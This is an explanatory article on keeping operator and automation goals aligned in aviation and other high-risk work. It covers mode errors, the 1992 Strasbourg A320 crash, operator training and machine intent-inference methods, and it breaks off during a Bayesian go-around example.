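# Operator training or machines that model the operator's goals: keeping humans and automation aligned in high-risk operations

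## What it means for an operator and a machine to share a goal

The goals of an operator and an automated system are aligned when what the machine is working towards is compatible with what the operator is trying to achieve at that moment. The operator is the person who directs or supervises the automation and answers for the outcome, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller or a physician. An autopilot's "goal" is the altitude, speed, heading or route towards which its computers steer the aircraft. Trouble starts when that target no longer fits the operator's purpose and nobody notices in time. Much of the research on this problem comes from airliner cockpits, though *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) reports the same patterns among physicians who use computer-based systems in critical care.

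### How supervisory control works

Pilots once controlled an aircraft by moving the flight controls and throttles continuously. On a modern transport aircraft, automated systems do most of that work except at takeoff and, usually, landing. The pilot sets targets and watches the result, which engineers call supervisory control. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes two computers between the pilot and the task. The first takes the pilot's instructions, displays what the aircraft is doing, and sends commands to the second, which drives the engines and control surfaces.

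Olson uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of five jobs that remain for the person. The operator plans what the machine should do, "teaches" it by entering targets, monitors its performance, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the episode. Each job has its own errors. A pilot can form a bad plan or enter a good one incorrectly, and a wrong entry made before the aircraft leaves the gate may have no effect until hours into the flight.

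Whether an operator and a machine share a goal depends largely on the mode, the setting that determines which target the automation pursues and how it responds to a given input. Turning a knob the same way can produce very different manoeuvres in two modes. Woods and Sarter define a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that would suit one mode while the device is in another. Such an error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system whose response to an input depends on it, so they refuse to call it either human error or machine failure.

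Operators predict what a system will do using a mental model, a working understanding of how it behaves. When the automation does something they did not expect, it is called an automation surprise. According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the operator's mental model has a gap, and the displays give weak feedback about what the machine is doing and will do next. Crews usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behavior, for example when it flies through the altitude where they expected it to level off, and seldom from the displays that report the automation's state. By then the misunderstanding may be minutes old, and little time may remain to recover.

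An operator and a machine can conflict in two ways. In a goal conflict, the machine's target is incompatible with what the operator wants. In an implementation conflict, the two share a target but the machine pursues it in a way the operator does not want. Suppose air traffic control assigns an arriving flight a different runway. The pilot enters the change in the flight management computer, which stores the planned route, and on some aircraft the computer then deletes the altitude limits stored for the arrival. The pilot and the computer still share a target, the new runway. The designers reasoned that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which makes the old limits useless. But when the change is only a sidestep to a parallel runway, the controller expects the pilot to follow the old limits. Olson points out that the computer has no information about which kind of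 change the pilot intends and no way to get it from the pilot.

Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, use "goal conflict" more narrowly, to mean an air traffic instruction that clashes with other constraints on the flight or that the aircraft cannot carry out, such as an order to descend to an altitude above its present one. Their implementation conflicts include automation that does less than the pilot expects and automation that does more, as with the deleted altitude limits.

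### The descent towards Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while descending towards Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The fullest account is the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), which the French transport ministry's investigators compiled from the flight recorders, simulator trials and the wreckage.

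The captain had planned to make an instrument landing approach to one end of the runway and then circle to land from the other. When the controller warned of a delay, he decided instead to fly the complete procedure for an approach to runway 05, on which the crew had to manage the descent by checking height against distance from a radio beacon. The controller offered radar guidance to shorten the procedure, and the captain accepted. In his briefing to the co-pilot, he converted the chart's 5.5 per cent slope into an angle of 3.3 degrees. The crew wanted to descend steadily at about that angle, which at their speed meant losing roughly 800 feet per minute.

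The A320's autopilot had two modes for such a descent. In flight path angle mode the pilot selected an angle in degrees, and in vertical speed mode a rate in feet per minute. A single button changed both the vertical mode and the horizontal reference, because the designers had paired vertical speed with heading and flight path angle with track over the ground. The controller was guiding the flight by headings, and the captain flew those turns in heading mode, which put the autopilot in vertical speed mode too. Air Inter's procedure called for switching to track and flight path angle before the final turn, but the investigators thought he might have delayed the switch to make the controller's instructions easier to follow.

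Both modes used the same knob and display window. *Airbus A320-111*, an account of the accident by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains that a descent angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33". Setting either value took the same hand movement, since one click of the knob meant a tenth of a degree in one mode and 100 feet per minute in the other. The numerals were three times as large as the letters that showed the mode.

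The aircraft began to descend at 18:19:39, at the correct distance from the beacon. Its descent rate settled at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the intended rate, and it hit the mountain just under a minute later.

The investigators could not establish for certain how that target got into the autopilot. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) describes two explanations as quite probable. Either the crew believed they had selected flight path angle mode, but had forgotten to change modes or pressed the wrong button, or they meant to stay in vertical speed mode and the captain mechanically dialled the "33" he remembered from the briefing. The commission thought an equipment fault very improbable. In both probable cases, the crew's goal conflicted with the autopilot's, because the crew wanted a gentle slope and the autopilot was holding a steep rate of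 descent that they had selected by mistake.

The crew had several ways to notice the error. The active mode appeared in small letters on the control panel and again on the main flight display, where a white box surrounded each new mode for ten seconds. The vertical speed reading turned amber, the nose was abnormally low and the airspeed was rising. At nine nautical miles from the beacon, where procedure called for a height check, the aircraft was about 550 feet below the minimum. But the main display showed only the selected heading, altitude and speed, so the pilots could not check the selected vertical value there. The vertical speed needle stopped at 2,000 feet per minute, and anything beyond that appeared only as digits. The flight director, a pair of crossed bars that guides the pilot onto the commanded path, could not reveal the error because it only compares the aircraft with its target.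 Its bars were centred because the aircraft was following the wrong target exactly.

Both pilots were busy lining up with the runway after a turn that had brought them in too tightly. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain extended the airbrakes to contain the rising speed, without asking why it was rising. The Commission of Investigation thought this most probably showed almost total confidence that the autopilot would do what he had asked, or what he thought he had asked. It did not treat such confidence as simply a fault. An operator with no confidence in a system would have to check it continuously, which nobody can do. Confidence determines how long an operator waits between checks, and on this approach the aircraft crashed before the next one.

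The machine had much less information to work with. Two people discussed the plan for a 3.3-degree slope, while the autopilot received only a mode and a number. The number was not absurd in itself, since the same aircraft had been descending from cruising altitude at 4,800 feet per minute eight minutes earlier. But the display software did have a relevant rule, which classed a descent faster than 2,000 feet per minute as abnormal once the aircraft was within 2,500 feet of the ground. The aircraft met that condition for roughly the last 40 seconds, but the rule only changed a colour on the display.

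Instructors saw this kind of confusion fairly often in A320 training, and the investigators estimated from reported incidents that such errors went undetected for some time about once in every 100,000 flying hours. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. The Commission of Investigation's *Steps Taken and Additional Recommendations* (1993) called for better training on this type of approach and for airlines to avoid, as far as possible, pairing two pilots who were both new to the aircraft. According to the FAA, the display was also changed after the accident to show vertical speed with two extra zeros, so that the same entry would read "-3300". Better training and crew pairing make the operator less likely to err, while the new display makes the machine's target easier to recognise. The commission never showed that either the crew's preparation or the display alone had caused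 the crash.

### Three ways in which goals part

Strasbourg is the clearest case of a machine that never had the operator's goal. The pilots had a goal in mind and talked about it, but they entered something else into the autopilot. A slip of the finger, a mode error or a misread chart can cause this. The operator needs a chance to compare the entry with the intention, and the comparison is hardest when the wrong entry looks almost the same as the right one, as with "33".

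An operator and a machine can also stop sharing a goal when the operator's goal changes and the machine's does not. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots a questionnaire that included one such case. An aircraft is climbing to an assigned altitude, and the autopilot has just begun to level it off when the controller assigns a lower altitude that the aircraft has already passed. The pilot enters the new altitude, but the aircraft keeps climbing because the autopilot is in altitude capture mode and no longer responds to new altitude entries. This problem does not arise when a pilot flies by hand. Of the 89 pilots who received this scenario, 44 gave only explanations that the researchers accepted and 37 gave none that they accepted. Both altitude entries were correct, so rechecking them would not have helped. The pilot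 needed to know when the autopilot responds to a change. On long flights, goals may also differ because a relief crew has to supervise a plan that other pilots entered and that it would not have chosen.

In a third group of cases, the designers weighed risks differently from the operator. Designers set some of a machine's targets themselves. Autopilots, and the flight control software on the most advanced aircraft, always keep airspeed between a minimum and a maximum, and on some aircraft the pilot cannot override these limits. The case for the limits is strong because they prevent manoeuvres that could break or stall the aircraft. Olson objects that designers cannot foresee every situation in which a pilot might have good reason to exceed them. A pilot who cannot override the limits is legally and morally responsible for the flight without having full authority over it, which Olson calls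 the responsibility-authority double bind.

Airlines and regulators make similar judgements when they decide which warnings a crew will have. The Strasbourg aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is closing on terrain. The United States had made the system compulsory for large airliners in the 1970s, and crashes of controlled aircraft into the ground fell sharply. French test flights had produced so many false alarms that the government declined to require it, and Air Inter, which took part in the trials, chose not to fit it. In the Commission of Investigation's simulation, the first useful alarm sounded about 18 seconds before impact, early enough for a crew that reacted promptly to pull up. The investigators were not certain that the system would have saved the flight. They concluded that the crew would very probably have ignored the alarm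 if they had heard false ones earlier on the same approach and learned to expect them there, but would very probably have obeyed it if they had trained regularly and approach paths had been designed to avoid false alarms.

Training can help a pilot notice a wrong entry or understand how altitude capture works, but it cannot settle a disagreement about risk. A pilot may understand a speed limit perfectly and still want to exceed it in some emergency. Even if a machine estimated the pilot's goal correctly, someone would still have to decide whether that goal or the designer's limit should prevail.

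### Different goals that do not conflict

An operator and a machine should not be required to hold the same goal. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the National Academies' review of research on people working with AI in military operations, draws on the study of human teams. It says that effective teammates need aligned goals, but concedes that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear". The difficulty is that team members have different tasks, roles and responsibilities, so their goals naturally differ. According to the review, good teammates understand the team's overall goal, and their individual goals may be quite different as long as they do not conflict.

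In an ordinary cockpit, one pilot steers while the other handles the radio and sets the flaps, and neither needs to adopt the other's immediate aim. Likewise, an autopilot that holds airspeed while the captain thinks about the weather has a different goal from the captain's, but a compatible one. Compatibility is therefore a better test than sameness, but the result can depend on how broadly a goal is described. If the Strasbourg crew's goal was "descend towards the runway", the autopilot shared it but carried it out disastrously, which would make the accident an implementation conflict. If the goal was "hold a slope of 3.3 degrees", the crew and the autopilot were in conflict from the start. The narrower description is more useful because it names the target that the autopilot held and that the crew could have checked. The next instruction from the ground can also make compatible targets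 incompatible, so alignment needs continual upkeep.

The National Academies committee largely left the question of how to provide that upkeep to future research. It found that knowledge of how goals stay aligned in large, dispersed and changing teams is limited, and suggested that AI might one day alert a team when its members' goals conflict. In its conclusions, the committee called training essential for building accurate mental models of AI systems. It also listed possibilities that need more study, including interfaces that let people direct a machine by goals and ways of giving the machine information about human goals. The committee did not choose between these approaches, but others have argued for one or another as the main defence, and three positions have emerged.

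One position is that operators can keep the goals aligned themselves if training teaches them, for every mode, what the machine controls, which data it uses, which target it pursues and what it will do when it reaches or misses that target. Another is that the machine should estimate the operator's goal from the operator's actions and the circumstances, and use that estimate to adjust its help or warn of a conflict. The third is that the machine should show its current target and next actions clearly and let the operator state goals and redirect it while it works, so that neither has to guess.

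## The case for training operators

People who put training first start from the fact that pilots remain responsible for where the aircraft goes when the autopilot is steering. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), its current guidance to airlines, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns against policies that cover only the use of automation, because they can shift responsibility for the flight path from the pilots to the machine. The FAA uses the term "unintended autoflight state" for when automation guides the aircraft in a way the pilots do not want, whatever the cause. It expects trained pilots to prevent, recognise and recover from such states.

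Operators can also understand situations that the designers never imagined. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. A faulty sensor triggered it on the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines flights that crashed. A person watching that sensor's signal would have concluded that the sensor had failed, because it indicated a stall from the start of the flight while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. MCAS acted when its listed conditions were met and could not check whether a stall was plausible. But operators need to see the relevant information and have enough attention free to interpret it. The pilots' instruments did not display the signal, and many other alarms occupied them by the time MCAS acted.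 Van Paassen and colleagues nevertheless expect operators to need training for unforeseen failures even after AI enters the workplace.

Training also has a practical advantage, because an airline can change what its pilots know and do without asking a manufacturer to redesign an autopilot and certify it again. One airline in the FAA guidance required a passenger announcement whenever the aircraft passed 10,000 feet. This distracted one pilot just when new radio frequencies and altitude clearances were likely, so the airline dropped the rule. Some gaps in knowledge look just as easy to close. For example, an hour's lesson could teach altitude capture to the pilots in the questionnaire study who could not explain it.

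### What the training teaches

Training in mode logic is meant to give pilots an accurate mental model of the automation. The FAA wants them to read every entry on the flight mode annunciator, the part of the display that shows the active modes, and to explain how each mode affects the aircraft and its other systems. One lesson is that in some modes the autopilot holds airspeed by raising or lowering the nose, while in others the autothrottle holds it by changing engine thrust. A pilot who confuses the two may wait for the engines to correct a falling speed when they won't. Pilots who understand the modes should be able to predict what the aircraft will do next, which they need to do when a clearance changes and the old target stays in force.

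Checking is meant to catch a wrong target soon after it enters the machine. An FAA safety notice sums up the habit as "Select, and then verify". After each selection on the control panel, the pilot looks at the annunciator to see which mode has engaged. At Strasbourg, that check would have exposed the error if the crew believed they were in flight path angle mode. The other probable explanation is that they wanted vertical speed mode and dialled in the wrong number, which the check would have missed. For such cases the FAA recommends reasonableness checks, in which pilots compare an entry or a result with a rule of thumb. A crew expecting to lose about 800 feet per minute would have had reason to question 3,300. Checks are needed because pilots often miss their own errors. They failed to notice 44 per cent of a sample of errors in entering data or using automated systems, according to a 2015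 airline industry report cited by the FAA.

Calling out changes involves the second pilot. Some airlines teach pilots to confirm an entry with each other, activate it, monitor the modes and the aircraft's response, and intervene if the result is wrong. If the pilot flying does not correct a deviation, the other pilot points it out, then suggests an action, and finally takes the controls. The FAA acknowledges that crews who call out every mode change sometimes stop when they become busy, which is when they are most likely to miss one. Some airlines therefore ask for callouts only when a change is unexpected or comes at a critical moment, such as an abandoned landing. This reduces the work but relies on pilots to recognise when a change is not the one they planned.

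Pilots learn to switch to a simpler form of control when the automation does something puzzling. For example, if the computer is not following the stored descent path, the pilot can select vertical speed mode and set the rate of descent directly, which leaves fewer hidden targets to work out. If the aircraft starts a climbing left turn when the pilot expected a level turn to the right, the pilot should disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle at once and fly by hand. The FAA discourages airlines from ranking these choices in fixed "levels", because pilots can combine the autopilot, autothrottle and other aids in many ways.

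Stepping down is sometimes the wrong response. In another of the FAA's examples, an aircraft on approach sinks slightly below its path and loses speed just as the windshear alarm sounds, and the guidance switches from landing to escaping the wind. The new guidance conflicts with the pilot's immediate goal for a good reason, and the pilot leaves it in place. Training therefore has to teach pilots to notice when two goals conflict and to judge which is better.

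Manual flying is the last resort when no setting produces what the pilot wants. The FAA expects pilots to be able to fly an entire flight without automated aids, though on average they hand-fly only a small part of each flight, usually takeoff and landing. In its analyses of accidents and incidents, it identified declining manual skill as a risk. It encourages airlines to let pilots hand-fly whole departures and arrivals when conditions allow, and it wants simulator exercises to continue to a realistic end. If a motor that trims the aircraft starts running without command, for example, the exercise should end with a landing. Stopping once the pilot has completed the memorised steps would leave out the diagnosis, the checklists and the long period of flying an aircraft that handles badly.

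Hand-flying also helps pilots monitor the automation. The FAA advises pilots to keep "mentally flying" while the autopilot is engaged, so that they can compare the aircraft's behaviour with what they expect. Pilots who seldom fly by hand will probably find it harder to know what to expect.

### Why training has lagged behind

Barry Strauch, a retired official of the US National Transportation Safety Board, asked why operators had kept making the same mistakes with automation for 30 years. He reviewed accident reports, regulators' studies and research on expertise in *The Automation-by-Expertise-by-Training Interaction* (Strauch, 2017), and concluded that several causes combine. Automated systems offer more functions than operators need, often through interfaces that make it harder to know what the system is doing. Training programmes lack the time and money to cover all of it. Operators therefore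 finish their courses without the expertise they need and try to gain it at work, but many never do. Strauch calls this an interaction because the causes have to be considered together. For example, a new function is less dangerous when operators have the expertise to use it, and a short course may be enough for a simple machine.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a companion paper, Strauch describes three landing accidents that fit this account. A DC-10 ran off a runway in New York in 1984, a Boeing 737 crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, and a Boeing 777 hit the edge of the runway at San Francisco in 2013. Each crew had left airspeed to the autothrottle and did not notice in time that it was no longer holding the speed they had selected. The autothrottle malfunctioned in the first two accidents. At San Francisco it had entered a mode that did not control speed, and neither the pilots nor the airline's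 managers and instructors knew that this could happen, because Boeing had not told its customers. The airline could have taught the feature in a few minutes if someone there had known about it.

Operators can pick up the wrong knowledge at work, as an accident on a cruise ship shows. The captain and the staff captain, a second senior officer, entered the wrong sea state into an automated navigation system and engaged it. The ship began to wander. When alarms warned that the system had reached its steering limit, they raised the limit to silence the alarms, which allowed wider turns. They then handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. When the turns grew, the second mate disconnected the system and steered by hand, as operators learn to do in an unfamiliar situation, but his steering made the swings larger. The ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Bridge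 recordings showed that the captain had been trying to learn the system from the staff captain, who knew less about it than he thought. Investigators listed inadequate training among the contributing causes. Stepping down to manual control also has a limit. It removed the machine's target, but the second mate did not know why the ship was turning and could not work that out while struggling to control it.

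Such informal learning is common in aviation as well. Strauch quotes a 2013 review by the US regulator, which found that in many cases pilots "train themselves during unsupervised line operations". The main reason is that training costs a company money and earns none, so managers have little incentive to go beyond the regulator's minimum or the next skills test. Strauch recommends designing automation to suit the expertise operators can be expected to have, and giving them the training they need. This supports the claim that ignorance causes many failures, but it does not support relying on training alone and leaving the automation unchanged.

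### Training people and machines as a team

Some researchers want to train the operator and the automation together. Their model is crew resource management, which teaches crews to use all the people, information and equipment available. It began after airliner accidents in the 1970s that investigators traced to poor teamwork. One crew ran out of fuel, and another was distracted from flying by a faulty landing gear light. Early courses borrowed from business schools and focused on personality and leadership style, which many pilots disliked. Airlines later concentrated on behaviour that an instructor can observe in a simulated flight. Crews now learn to expect errors, mention them without embarrassment, and correct them before they endanger the aircraft.

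*Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, proposes extending these methods to machines. In one existing technique, "Verbalize, Verify, Monitor", a pilot states an intended action, the other checks it against the plan, and both watch the result. This addresses goal alignment directly, because the crew compares the instruction with its purpose before the machine acts on it. If the Strasbourg captain had announced a flight path angle of minus 3.3 degrees as he set it, his co-pilot would have known which mode to look for.

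The extension would treat the automation as another member of the crew. Pilots would brief it on the weather, alternative airports and their concerns, as they brief one another. They would also set up "working agreements" that fix in advance who does what and under which conditions. For instance, the automation might follow a route on its own but have to ask the pilot before continuing if it detected a hazard. The pilot would remain the leader, responsible for the result, and would need extensive training in what the automation can and cannot do. Shively and colleagues urge airlines to revise their courses accordingly.

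Their paper is a proposal and does not report a trial. Much of the proposal also depends on machines that can take a briefing, explain a suggestion and question a plan. In today's version of the technique, a second person who already knows where the flight is going does the verifying. A conventional autopilot cannot do that job, even if its pilots are well trained in communicating with it.

In 2022, a National Academies committee considered joint training for military teams that include AI. It judged that AI was brittle, had limited perception and lacked a model of cause and effect, so people would have to manage it carefully. Asiala and McCarthy (2025), in *Team Training in the Age of AI*, list the committee's research priorities for training: what to teach, whether traditional methods still work, how to give people accurate expectations, and how to build trust. These questions are still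 open, so the case for joint training rests mainly on reasoning about how teams work.

That reasoning is strongest where people and machines depend closely on each other. People who exchange information and help with a machine throughout a task have to know how the machine has interpreted what they tell it, but they need to know little about a machine that does a separate job and only has its results added to theirs. People often expect an AI teammate to perform flawlessly and communicate with ease, according to research that Asiala and McCarthy cite, and practising with the real system could correct that. But researchers disagree about what people should practise. Some compare an AI system with a human colleague, others with a working dog under a handler, and others with a tool. A course for colleagues would emphasise conversation, while a course for tool users would emphasise operation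 and limits. Instructors may have to repeat part of any course whenever an update changes how the AI behaves.

### Whether the knowledge arrives in time

Supporters of training have to show that operators can use what they learned months earlier when a rare event leaves them little time. At Strasbourg the crew had less than a minute. In an influential paper on automation, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that operators who have to act quickly can use only minimal information, and that they need time to check and think before they can draw on wider knowledge. A pilot who can explain a mode perfectly in an examination may still fail to think of it while turning towards a runway.

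Simulators narrow this gap, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Strauch adds that practising one surprise may not help with a similar one. When an oil pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, its controllers attributed the alarms to a harmless break in the flow. They held to that explanation for more than 17 hours and twice restarted the pumps, forcing more oil through the rupture. They had trained on simulators, but the exercises had become routine. They had plenty of time to respond but failed to recognise that this situation was different. The FAA accepts that no course can cover every malfunction and wants pilots to learn to recognise the effects of failures, including partial ones. Experiments that surprise trained operators directly test whether they can do this.

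Critics think that people often call for more training because an investigation stopped too early. According to *Perspectives on Human Error*, the search for causes tends to end at the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently. People then call for remedial training, greater effort and stricter procedures, while the system that led to the error stays in place. The three landing accidents lend this objection some support. Aviation usually responds to an accident by changing training, procedures or oversight, yet crews made the same error again 25 years after the first crash and once more four years later. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, a talk on another accident, describes a case in which no training, written guidance or likely experience would have protected the people involved.

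Defenders of training reply that its failures prove little because most operators have never been trained well. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, make the most detailed case. They studied the US Army's Patriot missile system after Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An Army board of inquiry had criticised the crews' training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgment. Hawley and colleagues found courses that ended on a fixed date whether or not trainees had reached the standard, and practice sessions with no expert to explain mistakes. A trainee could pass every item on a task list and still be "clueless" about how to fight an air battle.

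The courses were also short. Hawley and colleagues estimated that an American officer could qualify to direct a Patriot battery's fire after about eight months of Patriot training, half of it on the job. Israel required at least 31 months of training and unit experience for the equivalent post, and US controllers of long-distance air traffic needed 28 to 40 months. These comparisons make it hard to treat the Patriot crews as a fair test of what training can achieve, though they do not prove that the longer programmes worked better. Hawley and colleagues did not claim to know how long training should be.

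However, if every failure counts as evidence of poor training, no accident could count against the case for training. Its defenders would have to define good training in advance and then test trainees who had received it on events they had not practised. They would also have to find organisations willing to pay for such training.

In the better training that Hawley and colleagues describe, developers would test the automation until they knew where and why it fails, and would tell the operators frankly. Crews would then practise in those situations to learn when to trust the machine and when to doubt it. They would also face surprises they had not been briefed on, because crews that only repeated the anomalies of the last war would soon learn those by rote too. Even then, Hawley and colleagues were not sure that well-prepared operators could decide correctly when to trust the machine, and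 they treated system design as the other half of the solution.

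## The case for machines that infer what the operator is trying to do

However well a crew is trained, the autopilot holds a mode and a number and has nothing to compare them with. At Strasbourg, the system had no record of the crew's plan for a gentle slope, so it could not detect that the autopilot's target contradicted that plan. Better-trained pilots might have caught the error, but they would still have been the only ones checking for it.

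Some people want the machine to have a model of what the operator is trying to achieve. In *GT-CATS*, Callantine, Mitchell and Palmer (1999) take the principle from the aviation researcher Charles Billings, who wanted people and automation to monitor each other, which each can do only with some knowledge of what the other intends. Mode training teaches pilots what the autopilot is trying to do, but an ordinary autopilot has no information about the pilot's goals.

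Such knowledge could also spare pilots from learning some of the software's quirks. For example, some flight computers now delete altitude limits when the pilot changes runways. A computer that could estimate whether the change was only a sidestep could keep those limits.

Inferring the operator's goals becomes more important as machines make more decisions on their own. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) describes the person and the machine as running separate cycles of observing, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds. The operator's intent and the machine's goals can conflict where the cycles meet. A fast machine may act several times on an outdated goal before the operator finishes one cycle.

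In intent inference, a machine estimates the operator's current goal or plan from the operator's actions and the context. An associate system uses these estimates to adjust its displays, advice or actions. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) compares an associate to a capable human colleague who takes the initiative when necessary but generally follows the operator's lead. By that standard, an advanced targeting system that does one job regardless of the operator's goals is still ordinary automation.

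### Matching actions to tasks and plans

Engineers began by describing the operator's job in a form that a computer could use. McCoy and Boys's *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems* describes intent inference as a model of human performance run backwards. Designers already used such models to predict how a pilot would form a plan to meet the demands of a situation, choose a procedure and carry it out. An associate starts from the pilot's behaviour and works back to the procedure, the purpose and the situation. This is harder because one action can serve many purposes. It also depends on the assumption that the action was deliberate and not a slip.

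OFMspert, a program that Christine Mitchell's group at Georgia Tech developed in the 1980s, illustrates the method. *Human-Computer Interaction in Distributed Supervisory Control Tasks* (Mitchell, 1989) describes its use in a simulated NASA control room, where an operator supervised computers and communications equipment shared by several satellites. The program contained a chart of the operator's job, from broad functions down through tasks to single actions. The chart also specified the conditions under which each activity made sense. A hardware failure, for example, activated the task of replacing the failed unit.

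The program kept the currently plausible goals, plans and tasks in a shared store called a blackboard. When the operator entered a command, OFMspert linked it to every task on the blackboard that the command could support. It then checked those links against practical constraints, such as whether a replacement unit was available. An operator who opened a schedule might be looking for spare equipment or for time to fit in another satellite, and the program could keep both explanations until later actions made one more likely.

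Mitchell's group had less success when it applied the method to the Boeing 727. Pilots of that older aircraft navigated mainly through continuous adjustments, which a chart of separate steps represented poorly. Callantine and colleagues next built GT-CATS, which tracked Boeing 757 and 767 pilots as they used the autopilot. Selecting a mode or setting an altitude is a distinct event that a computer can record.

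GT-CATS predicts the pilot's next action and compares the prediction with what the pilot does. If they differ, the program determines whether the action fits another valid way of reaching the goal or may be an error. It also checks for late or missing actions. It needs information about the aircraft's state, the standard procedures and the pilot's goals, so much of what it infers is the pilot's method. If a pilot privately abandoned the goal, GT-CATS would detect only that the pilot's actions no longer fitted any expected method.

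A program called OPAL could search more widely. It inferred pilots' intent for the Pilot's Associate, a US Air Force project to build an assistant for fighter pilots. OPAL used a chart in which each goal led to several plans and each plan led to smaller goals. As Callantine and colleagues explain, it first checked whether an action belonged to a procedure already under way. If not, it looked for an active plan that the action could support, and then for any other plan or goal that made sense in the circumstances. It classified the action as a possible error only if all these searches failed. Treating error as the last explanation suits skilled operators, who often have good reasons for departing from the expected plan.

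The Army's version, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, was a five-year, $80 million programme for a future attack and scout helicopter. Miller describes a task network that covered everything the two pilots could do in the aircraft, including alternative methods, and a context model that held the estimated state of the aircraft and the battlefield. Before takeoff, the network received the mission plan. In flight, the pilots' actions and outside events started and ended tasks in the network, which gave the associate a running list of what the crew was doing and would probably do next.

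The crew could also depart from the plan. Suppose soldiers fire rifles at the helicopter. Its sensors cannot detect small-arms fire, so the context model does not change. But the pilot swerves, points a weapon in a new direction and starts talking on the radio. The associate's crew intent estimator matches these actions to a stored template for a task called "Actions on Contact" and revises the task network. Four small buttons in front of each pilot show the inferred mission context and the most important current task for each pilot and for the associate. The pilot can press a button to correct a wrong inference.

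Templates suit this work because the Army plans helicopter procedures in great detail and crews train in them extensively. This training makes inference easier because a crew that follows familiar procedures acts in patterns the machine can recognise. Both the templates and the training help least in an emergency for which nobody has written a procedure.

Newer software can generate plans for comparison, so fewer need to be stored as templates. *FRICO* (Jamakatel, Morchedi and Kiam, 2023) describes an assistant for people who fly ultralight aircraft alone. It combines eye-tracking data with movements of the controls to identify what the pilot is doing. A planning program then searches a hierarchy of cockpit tasks for the shortest plan that accounts for those actions. The assistant can use the same hierarchy to produce instructions when the pilot asks for help. The shortest plan is a sensible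 first guess, but it doesn't show whether another plan was nearly as short.

### Estimating tasks and priorities

A hidden Markov model can rank the tasks an operator might be doing. The task is the hidden state, which the machine cannot observe, and the operator's button presses and lever movements are clues to it. The model needs the probability that each task will follow another and the probability of each clue during each task. After every new clue, it recalculates the probability of each task.

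A-PiMod, a European project to make cockpit automation more like a crew member, built a model to infer the crew's current task, using recordings of simulated flights by professional airline crews. An expert labelled the recordings with eight tasks, including setting the flaps, changing altitude and monitoring. The researchers counted how often one task followed another and how often each cockpit action accompanied each task. They adjusted the counts so that the model would not treat a sequence as impossible because it was missing from the recordings. In use, the model was meant to receive new observations 20 times a second.

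These tasks are much narrower than what a pilot would normally call a goal. A machine may identify with almost complete certainty that the pilot is changing altitude, yet be unable to determine whether the reason is traffic, weather or a controller's instruction. The researchers planned to study more complex tasks and to add eye-tracking and information about the situation.

A machine may correctly infer the task but not how the operator wants it done. *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams* (Schneider, 2020) addresses this by representing the operator's intent as a list of constraints and a hierarchy of "quality goals", whose order of importance changes with the situation. For example, two operators might send a drone to the same place, one wanting it to arrive quickly and the other wanting it to stay out of sight. A program that inferred only the destination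 would serve one of them badly. Schneider's framework therefore deals mainly with implementation conflicts.

Schneider criticises earlier associate systems for assuming that operators want to reach their goals by the methods designers built into the software. Operators also had difficulty seeing and correcting those systems' reasoning. He asked operators of a simulated remotely piloted aircraft to rank their quality goals at several points during a mission. He then trained a program to estimate these rankings from data about the situation and the operator's actions. The same rankings could in principle guide several automated systems at once, such as a drone's autopilot and its route planner.

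### Calculating whether a pilot is going around

Bayes' rule provides a general way to combine what a machine expected with what it has since observed. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses a common form of the calculation:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) ∏ P(action | state, g)

The left side is the probability that the operator has goal g, given the actions so far. P(g) is the probability of that goal before those actions. ∏ means the machine multiplies the probabilities of the individual actions, each of which depends on the goal and the state of the world at that moment. ∝ means the machine must then scale the results so the probabilities of all the goals add up to one.

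To find the probability of an action, the machine can calculate how well that action serves each goal. A common assumption is that people usually choose efficient actions but sometimes choose others:

P(action | state, g) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

Here an action's cost is the cost of the best route to the goal that begins with that action, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the lower-cost route. Suppose one action has a cost of 2 and another has a cost of 4. If β is 1, the person is about 7.4 times as likely to take the action with the lower cost. If β is 0, the two are equally likely, and the choice gives the machine no information.

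Consider an aircraft close to the runway in poor weather. The machine starts with a probability of 0.9 that the pilot intends to land and 0.1 that the pilot intends to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. Thrust and pitch then rise together. Assume that this happens 5 per cent of the time when a pilot is continuing to land, perhaps to correct a low approach, and 80 per cent of the time when a pilot is going around. The calculation is:

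- Landing: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045
- Go-around: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

The two results add up to 0.125, so the probability of a go-around is 0.08 divided by 0.125, or 0.64. A go-around was unlikely a moment ago and is now the better explanation, but the pilot may well still be landing.

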